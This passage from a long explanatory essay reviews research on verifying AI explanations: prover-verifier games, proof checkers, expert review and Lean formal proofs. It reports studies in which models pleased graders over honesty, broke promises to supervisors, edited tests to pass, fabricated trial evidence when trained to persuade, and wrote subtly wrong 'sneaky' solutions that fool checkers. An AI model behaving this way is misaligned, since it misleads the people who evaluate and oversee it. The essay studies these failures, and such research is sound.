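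The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem. The training program cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's output to 384 tokens. The output limit may have encouraged dense code, which would explain some of the programs that evaluators found hard to read.

According to the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's limitations were an intentional part of the design, because shortened texts and missing information are realistic features of human evaluation. The first author added that the judges in Khan and colleagues' debate experiment hadn't seen the whole story either. The critics answered that those judges had other help, and that the paper never mentions these choices. (An appendix does list the reward model's inputs, with no passage among them, but it says nothing about shortening the passages for the model.)

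The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model being trained. Many evaluators can't read all the relevant material, and they need explanations most. But a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a passage would let it read the passage.

The critics didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would accept wrong answers from the corrected model. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. But the original experiment no longer supports the claim that a standard training pipeline produces the effect, or produces one this large.

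The measurements still show that people who could read the passage accepted far more wrong answers after the model had trained against a judge that couldn't check its arguments. The experiment is best read as a test of what happens when a model can't improve its answers and its reward can't detect mistakes. The corrected run is a better guide to questions that the model can learn to answer and the reward model can check. Whether a large program has a backdoor could be either kind of question, depending on how good the model is at finding backdoors and how much of the program the evaluator can follow.

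### Learning what the grader wants

More recently, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model changes its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. Trying to please the grader and trying to do what the developers intend lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers made the two conflict.

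They trained two copies of each version on invented news articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
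| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. A similar shift appeared in harmless choices of coding style. During training, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or leadership, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example in which a user asked a late version for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

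Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On one coding-style choice, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2.

The evidence that grader-pleasing grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the researchers measured actions and coding style, not explanations. If the result extends to explanations, a model trained under a rule such as "approve only answers that cite a source and admit some uncertainty" could learn to include both, whether or not the source supports the answer.

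There is direct evidence that a reward can make explanations less candid. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra problems with a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use those solutions. Standard reward models scored correct answers highly, but scored them lower if the explanation admitted to using the book. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring of 16 responses to each problem, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, and the share of explanations that mentioned the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

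Some of that improvement may be real, because picking the best of 16 attempts also finds more correct working. That is less likely to explain the result of their other test, in which the model had to fill in "his" or "her" in a sentence about someone's job without relying on stereotypes. Keeping the highest-scoring response raised the share of stereotyped choices from 56.7% to 72.4%, while the share of explanations that acknowledged the job's influence rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. The reward model receives only the text, so it can't distinguish an unbiased choice from a biased one whose explanation sounds unbiased. Ferreira and colleagues reduced the problem by also giving the reward model information about how the answer depended on the forbidden information.

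### Training to persuade

Rewarding a model only for persuasion, an extreme form of rewarding approval, can make its claims less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain talked to AI models about political issues. In one experiment, the researchers generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and used the one that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive. With open-weight models, this moved people's opinions by an extra 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

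Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, true or false. The false claims themselves didn't seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to make things up made more of them but was no more persuasive. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and about 30% of them were inaccurate. The averages were fewer than 6 claims and 16%. An evaluator with three minutes has 30 seconds to check each of 6 claims, one of them false, but only about 8 seconds to check each of 22, six or seven of them false.

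These were opinions on political questions, which usually have no answer key. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used a yes-or-no question with a fixed body of evidence. Their models played the prosecutor in criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, with a list of the evidence in each case, and argued for conviction over three rounds. Another language model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor was rewarded almost entirely for raising that probability.

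Before training, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, moved a juror who started at 10% up by an average of 49 percentage points. After 100 steps of training, the average rise was 86 points, and the model went from making up about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six. Sound arguments also moved the juror, but the reward didn't distinguish them from inventions. The trained models also became worse at recognising their own inventions when asked directly, so asking a model whether its explanation is true may be least useful after this kind of training.

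A language model may be easier to fool than a human juror, and the prosecutor always had to argue for conviction, whatever the evidence. But the experiment also tested remedies, and training the models to detect fabrications didn't reliably make them argue more honestly. The best results came from telling them which kinds of persuasion were acceptable and penalising the others, with a few examples of honest argument to start from. The penalty for invented evidence depends on another model checking each claim against the list of evidence, which an evaluator who has only the explanation doesn't have.

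## Can models be trained to write explanations that a weaker checker can verify?

Training a model to win a judge's approval goes wrong when the model learns to fool the judge and the judge doesn't improve. A prover-verifier game trains both the model and its judge. The model, called the prover, earns rewards for convincing a weaker model, the verifier, which learns to detect the prover's misleading arguments. Eventually, only arguments that the verifier can check should convince it.

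### Why the verifier has to commit first

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed the game for yes/no questions. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly. The prover sends it one message and earns a reward whenever the verifier says "yes", so the prover helps the verifier when the correct answer is yes and misleads it when the correct answer is no. The set-up resembles the complexity class NP, except that the two networks have to develop a form of proof during training, because nobody tells them what a witness looks like.

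In one test, the verifier had to decide whether a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares contained a small blue plus sign. It could look at only part of the grid, and the prover could suggest where. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the blue plus when there was one. Otherwise, it sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, which the verifier rejected.

Whether a form of proof develops depends on whether the prover or the verifier settles on a strategy first. Suppose the prover does, and half the answers are yes. The verifier then learns to use any information about the answer in the prover's messages. The prover's loss on each question is −ln p, where p is the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". If the messages let the verifier assign 90% to "yes" when the answer is yes and 10% when it is no, the prover's average loss is 1.20. If the messages reveal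 nothing, the verifier can only assign 50% every time, and the loss falls to 0.69, so the prover does best by sending messages unrelated to the answer.

If the verifier instead goes first and commits to saying "yes" only if it finds a blue plus at the coordinates it receives, noise no longer helps the prover. The prover can get a "yes" only by sending the coordinates of a real plus, which is impossible when there isn't one. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier leads, the game's equilibria, where neither side can gain by changing strategy, are exactly the strategies with completeness and soundness. The proof assumes that the verifier can follow some complete and sound rule, and that it commits before seeing the question. A verifier that already knew the question could score perfectly without checking anything, by always saying "yes" or always saying "no".

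This is a reason for human evaluators to decide in advance what counts as adequate support. If they instead learn which of a model's habits tend to accompany right answers, they are in the position of a verifier that moves after the prover.

Anil and colleagues trained the prover and verifier networks in alternation. They then froze the verifier and either kept training the prover or searched directly for messages that would fool the verifier. On the grid task, the frozen verifier accepted at most about 1% of false claims, while a verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated accepted all of them.

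### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They used grade-school maths problems, where the answer is a single number and the explanation is a worked solution. By legibility they mean how easy a solution is to check. The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier was trained with a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover.

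The prover played two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role it tried to write a right solution that the verifier would accept, and in the sneaky role a wrong one. Training went in rounds:

1. A fresh copy of the verifier learned to score right solutions above wrong ones. It trained on solutions by the original prover and the provers from earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong.
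2. A fresh copy of the prover practised both roles through reinforcement learning, with a reward based partly on the verifier's scores.
3. The round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones. The new solutions then joined the verifier's training examples.

In the theoretical version, v(z) is the verifier's score for a solution z, between 0 and 1, and c(z) is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier tries to make v(z) equal c(z). If h is the helpful solution to a question and s the sneaky one, the prover's reward is

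½ r(v(h), c(h)) + ½ r(v(s), 1 − c(s)).

The function r must always give a higher reward to a solution that fits its role than to one that doesn't. Among solutions that fit, it must give a higher reward for a higher score.

The rule that worked best in practice was cruder. The researchers took a batch of solutions to the same question and subtracted the average score from each one. A solution at or below the average received −1. A solution above it earned its margin if it fitted the role and lost its margin if it didn't. Here is an invented batch of four, with an average score of 0.5:

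| Solution | Score | Margin | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, right | 3 | +2.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| B, wrong | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| C, right | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| D, wrong | −2 | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover does worse with C, which is right but unconvincing, than with B, which is wrong but slightly convincing. This breaks the first condition, but a rule that always put the role first gave worse results. Under that rule, the helpful and sneaky solutions drifted into such different styles that even a very small classifier could tell them apart, so a verifier could score well by recognising the style without checking any maths.

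### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Kirchner and colleagues proved that completeness and soundness hold exactly when the game is at an equilibrium with the verifier leading. The theorem assumes the prover can choose any solution to any question, so if some text would fool the verifier, the sneaky prover will produce it. A real sneaky prover finds only the text its training leads it to, so its failure to fool a verifier doesn't show that the verifier is sound.

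The proof also assumes that some verifier judges every solution correctly. Such a verifier certainly exists if its ability is unlimited, because it could solve the problem itself and compare the final answers. A small model or a hurried person may not be able to do this. The theorem therefore describes a successful game but doesn't show that a weak verifier can reach that outcome.

The experiments suggest that the verifier's size relative to the prover affects training. Training went similarly for verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, but became unstable with a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. One prover, asked how old somebody's father was, wrote a rambling solution that concluded that he paid 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier didn't get harder to fool.

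Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the smallest verifier couldn't check the solutions at all, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings. A verifier able to solve the problem may also have less need to read the working, which would give the prover less reason to make it clear.

To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new provers solely to fool them. After the first round, verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size withstood 8,000 training steps of every such attack. Verifiers a thousandth of its size remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth round.

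### Could people check the solutions?

For comparison, the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

They then collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people on solutions from different models and stages of training, allowing 45 seconds for each solution and no paper or calculator. People judged the original model's solutions reliably, but became slower and less accurate when judging solutions from the prover trained only for right answers. The decline was greatest on problems that this prover often got wrong, where checking matters most.

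Part of the decline may come from the scoring. People were told to judge the whole solution, but the researchers seem to have labeled solutions right or wrong by the final number. One example in the instructions contains the statement "the pink frog is a green toad" but reaches the right total of 260 pounds. Rejecting it for that statement would apparently have counted as a mistake, though people were also told to be lenient about language.

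Over the rounds of the game, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for right answers, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained only for right answers. This comparison may overstate the tax, because Kirchner and colleagues could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but easier to follow.

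More recent models also vary widely in how much their reasoning helps a weaker reader. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open-weight models on maths, science and logic questions. They gave two small models increasingly long portions of each trace and recorded how often those models then answered correctly. More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces (correlation −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness, though the third most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking, ranked first.

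Roytburg and colleagues used only traces that led to right answers. A trace that helps a weak reader reach a right answer might be just as effective at leading that reader to a wrong one if the trace were wrong. The researchers did find that helpfulness gave some indication of how well weak models could verify maths and logic, but less of an indication for questions that depend on facts.

### What the sneaky solutions did to people

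The wrong solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' main human study were honest mistakes, because none came from a prover in the sneaky role. The only human evidence on deliberately misleading solutions comes from an earlier pilot, which the researchers warn may be flawed. Ten people had a minute to judge each solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. They caught fewer sneaky solutions from later rounds. If practice improved the participants' judgement, this drop understates how much more deceptive the solutions became, but if the participants were getting tired, the solutions may not have become more deceptive at all.

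The examples suggest that the errors became subtler. An early sneaky solution to a problem about lemonade includes speculation about the seller's relatives. A later one answers a problem in which two people need paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounds up to four gallons instead of three. The remaining steps follow correctly from that mistake, giving a cost of $100 per person instead of $75. Someone without a calculator could easily miss the division error.

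Kirchner and colleagues take the pilot as a sign that what is hard for a small verifier to check is also hard for people. If so, training against a small verifier is a reasonable substitute for training against people, who are slower and more expensive. But the verifier is retrained on the sneaky solutions after each round and people aren't, so people can still be fooled even as the verifier gets harder to fool. The two provers are also the same network with different instructions, so the developer ends up with a model that has learned to write wrong solutions people don't notice.

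### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could rewrite its working for the reader. Kim and Lee tried this. They trained a solver only to get school maths problems right, then trained a translator to turn the solver's working into a solution that a small verifier would accept. The translator had to keep the solver's answer. A "sneaky" translator received the right answer so that it could avoid it. It wrote convincing solutions with wrong answers.

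| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older method | 22.3% |

The translator barely reduced accuracy, but that is nearly guaranteed when training penalises it for changing the solver's answer, which it kept 99.8% of the time. The older method's poor result is harder to interpret because Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023, and changed several details of the training. In their version, the model also had to write its proof without working out the problem first, which they acknowledge may be another main cause of the low accuracy.

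A translation counts as faithful here if it ends with the solver's answer, even if it doesn't report how the solver found it. As with a primality certificate, this omission does no harm if the translation is a valid proof and the verifier is sound. But the solver is wrong 43% of the time, and the translator has to argue for those answers too. Kim and Lee's theorem covers this case by having both translators argue for a wrong answer to a verifier that can't be fooled.

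Their practical reward is meant to discourage the translator from arguing well for the solver's wrong answers. If the solver was wrong and the translator's solution scores above average, the translator loses the margin by which it beat the average, which can't be more than about 1.7 with four attempts per question. But it loses 2 points if its solution scores below average. The translator therefore still does better with a wrong solution that is slightly more convincing than average than with one that the verifier scores below average.

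Whether accepted answers can be trusted then depends on the verifier. Kim and Lee measured the system's accuracy, but not how often the verifier accepted wrong answers. If the solver is right 57% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers, it can accept at most about 6% of wrong answers for 95% of the accepted answers to be right.

They didn't test the translations on people either, and one of their examples shows why that matters. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver correctly adds 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator gives yesterday's 42, works out today's 126, and states the answer as 168 without adding the two. The sneaky translator shows the same two steps and answers 126.

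Every calculation in both solutions is correct. A reader can tell which answer is right only by noticing the missing addition and doing it, which is most of the work of solving the problem. Kim and Lee say the shorter solution gets "straight to the point", but it has lost the step that supports its answer. The training rewards whatever the small verifier accepts, and a verifier that can do the last step itself doesn't need it written out.

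### Replacing the answer key with a proof checker

All of these experiments used problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues needed the answers to train the verifier to recognize correct solutions and to reward the prover for fitting its role. But a developer who has an answer key can already check a short answer without an explanation. The method can help with questions that have no key only if the prover still writes clearly and the verifier still judges well on those questions. Kirchner and colleagues hope for this, but they trained on only one set of problems. They also note that some answers, such as whose face is in a photograph, may have no useful explanation in words.

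For some questions, a proof checker can replace an answer key. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained models to convince a fixed program that people had already proved sound, meaning that it has only a small chance of accepting a wrong answer. That limit holds for every question, but the model's success at convincing the program is guaranteed only on average, so it may fail to prove some of its right answers. If a model convinces the program 90% of the time, and the program accepts a wrong answer with probability at most 1%, the model must be right at least 89% of the time.

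Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, for example, is 6, and a proof consists of the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. Therefore, no pair of numbers would make the verifier accept a wrong answer.

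| How the model learned | Right answers | Answers with a valid proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to give proofs lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. Accepting only proved answers has a larger effect, because the user must then reject more than a third of the answers from the model in the second row, nearly all of them correct. Showing that model intermediate steps of the standard algorithm during training enabled it to prove most of these.

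The reinforcement learning stage didn't require the right answers. The model produced an answer and a proof, and training reinforced both if the verifier accepted them. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, and here it took millions of training steps. The model had only 6.3 million parameters, and each new kind of question would need its own verifier and a separately trained model.

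Proofs for training can be hard to find, so Amit and colleagues also suggest starting with a proof and building the question from it. For a Pratt certificate, someone can first pick the prime factors of n − 1, then multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. For example, multiplying five 2s and a 3 gives 96, and adding 1 gives 97, which is prime. However, the model may learn the habits of whoever built the questions and fail on other questions.

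They describe the now common use of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as an implementation of their method. The resemblance is close when the reward comes from a proof checker. But training against an answer key doesn't teach the model to prove its answers, and users have no key to consult once the model is in use. Most questions people ask also lack a verifier like the one for common divisors. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that this work relies on hand-built verifiers, and favours verifiers that learn.

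### Stronger models, but not weaker checkers

A learned verifier can now judge much harder mathematics than school word problems. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write competition proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that these problems often have no final number to compare with an answer key, and that models trained only on final answers frequently accepted invalid proofs.

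Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal errors, and the verifier learned to predict these scores. The verifier could get full marks for correctly giving a bad proof a low score even if it made up the errors it reported, so the researchers trained another model to check whether those errors were real. The average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as rated by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scoring was no less accurate.

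The researchers then rewarded the proof writer for proofs that the verifier scored highly and for honestly assessing its own work. As the proofs improved, the verifier needed harder examples. The researchers had the verifier examine each new proof many times and accepted a fault only if most follow-up checks confirmed it. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human scoring entirely.

On the hardest problems, the system kept revising until a proof passed 64 separate checks or it ran out of attempts. Human experts graded the results, giving it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam and finding that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems it usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

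Repeated checking helps most when the verifier's errors vary from one reading to the next. If the verifier misses a flaw 90% of the time, the flaw has only about a 1 in 850 chance of surviving 64 independent readings. More readings don't help with a flaw that the verifier always misses, and training a proof writer against that verifier can reward such flaws. Shao and colleagues had no sneaky prover to look for them.

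The verifier was also no weaker than the prover, since the same model ended up doing both jobs. So the project shows that models can learn to write and check long proofs without an answer key, given enough expert scoring at the start, but not that a smaller model or a non-expert could check those proofs.

Human verifiers also make mistakes even when they know what to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* shows how such mistakes limit a review made up of many small checks. Suppose each check has a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, and a person does each check correctly 98% of the time. With five checks, about 3% of false claims and 90% of true ones pass. With ten, only about 0.1% of false claims pass, but the reviewer also rejects nearly one in five true claims.

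Several small checks can still be better than one large one if they are much easier to do. In the paper's example, with assumed difficulty figures, five random checks of a matrix multiplication meet the chosen error limits, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same total effort does not. Checking a random timetable entry counts towards acceptance because it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, but asking the model to clarify its argument does not count. The paper's simulations used language models in place of people. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

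## How well do experts check long technical justifications, and when can a machine do it?

Most of the human evaluators so far had little expertise or only a few minutes per answer. Skilled people with more time might do much better. Leike bases his optimism about evaluation partly on a conference where such people review each other's papers.

### Two committees for every paper

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers together spend about 12 hours judging it. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept or reject them 77% of the time. Leike calls this rate incredibly high, given how much less effort went into the reviews than into the papers.

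The figure comes from an experiment by the conference's programme chairs. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, describe how they gave 882 randomly chosen papers to two separate committees. Their totals imply this breakdown:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 580 |

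The committees agreed on 679 papers, but 580 of those were rejections. On average, each committee accepted 22.7% of the papers. If both had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have both accepted 5% of the papers and both rejected 60%, agreeing on about 65%. Their actual agreement rate was about a third of the way from 65% to 100%.

The reviews still contain signal. One committee accepted 49% of the papers that the other had accepted, compared with 15% of those that the other had rejected. But a different committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers.

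Leike also cites 94% agreement on which papers to choose for talks. One committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common. They agreed on about 95% of all 882 papers because both left out nearly all of them, and choosing at random would have produced 94% agreement.

Some of the disagreement was harmless. When the chairs surveyed committee members about papers that only one committee had accepted, 48% of the responses described a borderline paper. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The chairs rejected four papers for a fatal flaw after one committee had accepted them.

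Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Suppose 100 papers each contain a well-hidden error, and each committee has an independent 10% chance of finding it. The committees will agree on about 82 of the papers, a higher rate than at NeurIPS, but on about 81 of those both will have missed the error. Leike warns in the same essay that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work.

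### Judging safety research proposals

Leike planned for AI systems to do alignment research and for people to evaluate it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested something close to this. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

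Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same research question matched the other researchers' scores 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgements that a researcher was strongly confident about.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and none of the other models did clearly better than chance.

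The 77% here is more impressive than the 77% at NeurIPS, because chance agreement is 50% instead of 65%. But it describes pairs that Baig and colleagues had selected for a clear difference in quality, and a developer can't choose to be asked only easy questions. The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that this was too little time for a considered opinion.

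More time would help with some of the disagreements. Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to attribute 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one researcher not knowing about earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from giving different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success. In those cases, a longer explanation might persuade one side without giving either side a way to find out who was right.

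Nobody carried out the proposals, so "accuracy" in this test means agreement with one confident researcher. A model that scored 100% would be predicting that researcher's preferences, including any mistakes.

### Finding errors in AI-written proofs

Proofs are a better test of expert checking, since experts are more likely to agree on what counts as a mistake. *IMProofBench* (2025), a collection of research-level problems, had several evaluators independently grade AI-written solutions to 18 questions. Pairs of evaluators agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. A grader can compare an end result with a known answer, but has to follow the argument to find a fault in it. The benchmark's usual graders know more about each question than these evaluators did, so they should be more reliable.

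Graders also disagree about much easier mathematics. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts gave exactly the same grade to only 21 of 65 answers, though this counts any difference in marks as disagreement. More worryingly, *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that when graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants disagreed about a student's proof, it was often because one of them had missed an error.

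Graders rarely report being unsure. The judges who labelled AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) could mark a judgement as uncertain, but did so for less than 3% of proofs. Their confidence may have been justified, but a developer who wanted to discard doubtful judgements would have found few marked as uncertain.

Experts can check long technical justifications carefully, but it takes a lot of their time. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 people with PhD-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

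An AI checker can reduce this work by pointing to suspected errors. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI checker had reported in AI-written proofs, and confirmed 26. For the other three, the checker had compared the proof with a more extensive human one and reported a missing case that the proof didn't need. So experts, like the programmers who reviewed CriticGPT's comments, can tell real errors from false alarms once they know where to look. The review provides little evidence about errors the checker didn't report.

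In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), an AI judge voted eight times on each proof, and human graders then examined 150 proofs from each of several groups.

| AI votes that found no error | Proofs that people accepted | Proofs in which people found a substantive error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 of 8 | 91.3% | 7.5% |
| 7 of 8 | 68.4% | 30.2% |
| 1–6 of 8 | 22.1% | 76.4% |

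Even when the vote is unanimous, a proof has a 7.5% chance of containing a substantive error, assuming that the people were right. A single dissenting vote raises that chance to 30%, so it is a useful warning.

Some of the remaining errors are probably in proofs that look correct. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an AI grader that sometimes gave high marks to solutions that had all the expected sections and lemmas but a false central claim.

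A mark scheme can make this worse. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) includes a wrong proof that a human grader scored 2 out of 7. The model Kimi-K2.5 gave it an average of 1.94 over 16 attempts without a mark scheme, but full marks every time with one. An evaluator who decides in advance what a good explanation should contain may therefore check whether each item is present instead of whether it is true.

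High correlations between AI and human grades can hide errors in grading individual proofs. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average marks for 14 models correlated with experts' marks at 0.96 and 0.93 on two sets of problems, which is good enough to rank the models. But averages can match even if the grader marks some proofs too high and others too low, and this one sometimes missed high-level logical errors. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular proof needs the grade for that proof to be right.

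### What a formal proof changes

Ordinary proofs leave out many small steps, so human and AI graders have to judge whether each written step follows. A formal proof includes these small steps and is written in a language with exact rules. Each step must follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of inference rules, such as the rule that "B" follows from "A" and "if A, then B". A short program called a kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

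The kernel needs no mathematical insight, and persuasive style doesn't affect it. It also removes the main advantage of an obfuscated argument, because it checks every claim instead of a sample.

For a long time, writing formal proofs took too much work for machine checking to be practical. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof had 13 million lines in Lean, the proof language most popular with mathematicians.

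On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one particular line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper.

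"The Riemann hypothesis is true" is a one-bit answer, and its explanation was 17 million lines long. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker, nanoda, checked the full proof in under 28 minutes and accepted it. The next day, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

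### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

A kernel confirms that the code proves a certain formal statement, but people have to confirm that this statement is the one they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, shows two lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

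That mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the code required *a* to be both greater than 0 and less than 0, no numbers would meet the conditions, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. A reader who saw only "Fermat's Last Theorem: verified" would be misled, even though the kernel had checked the proof correctly.

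The formal statement may also be weaker than the claim people associate with it. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader could easily assume it did.

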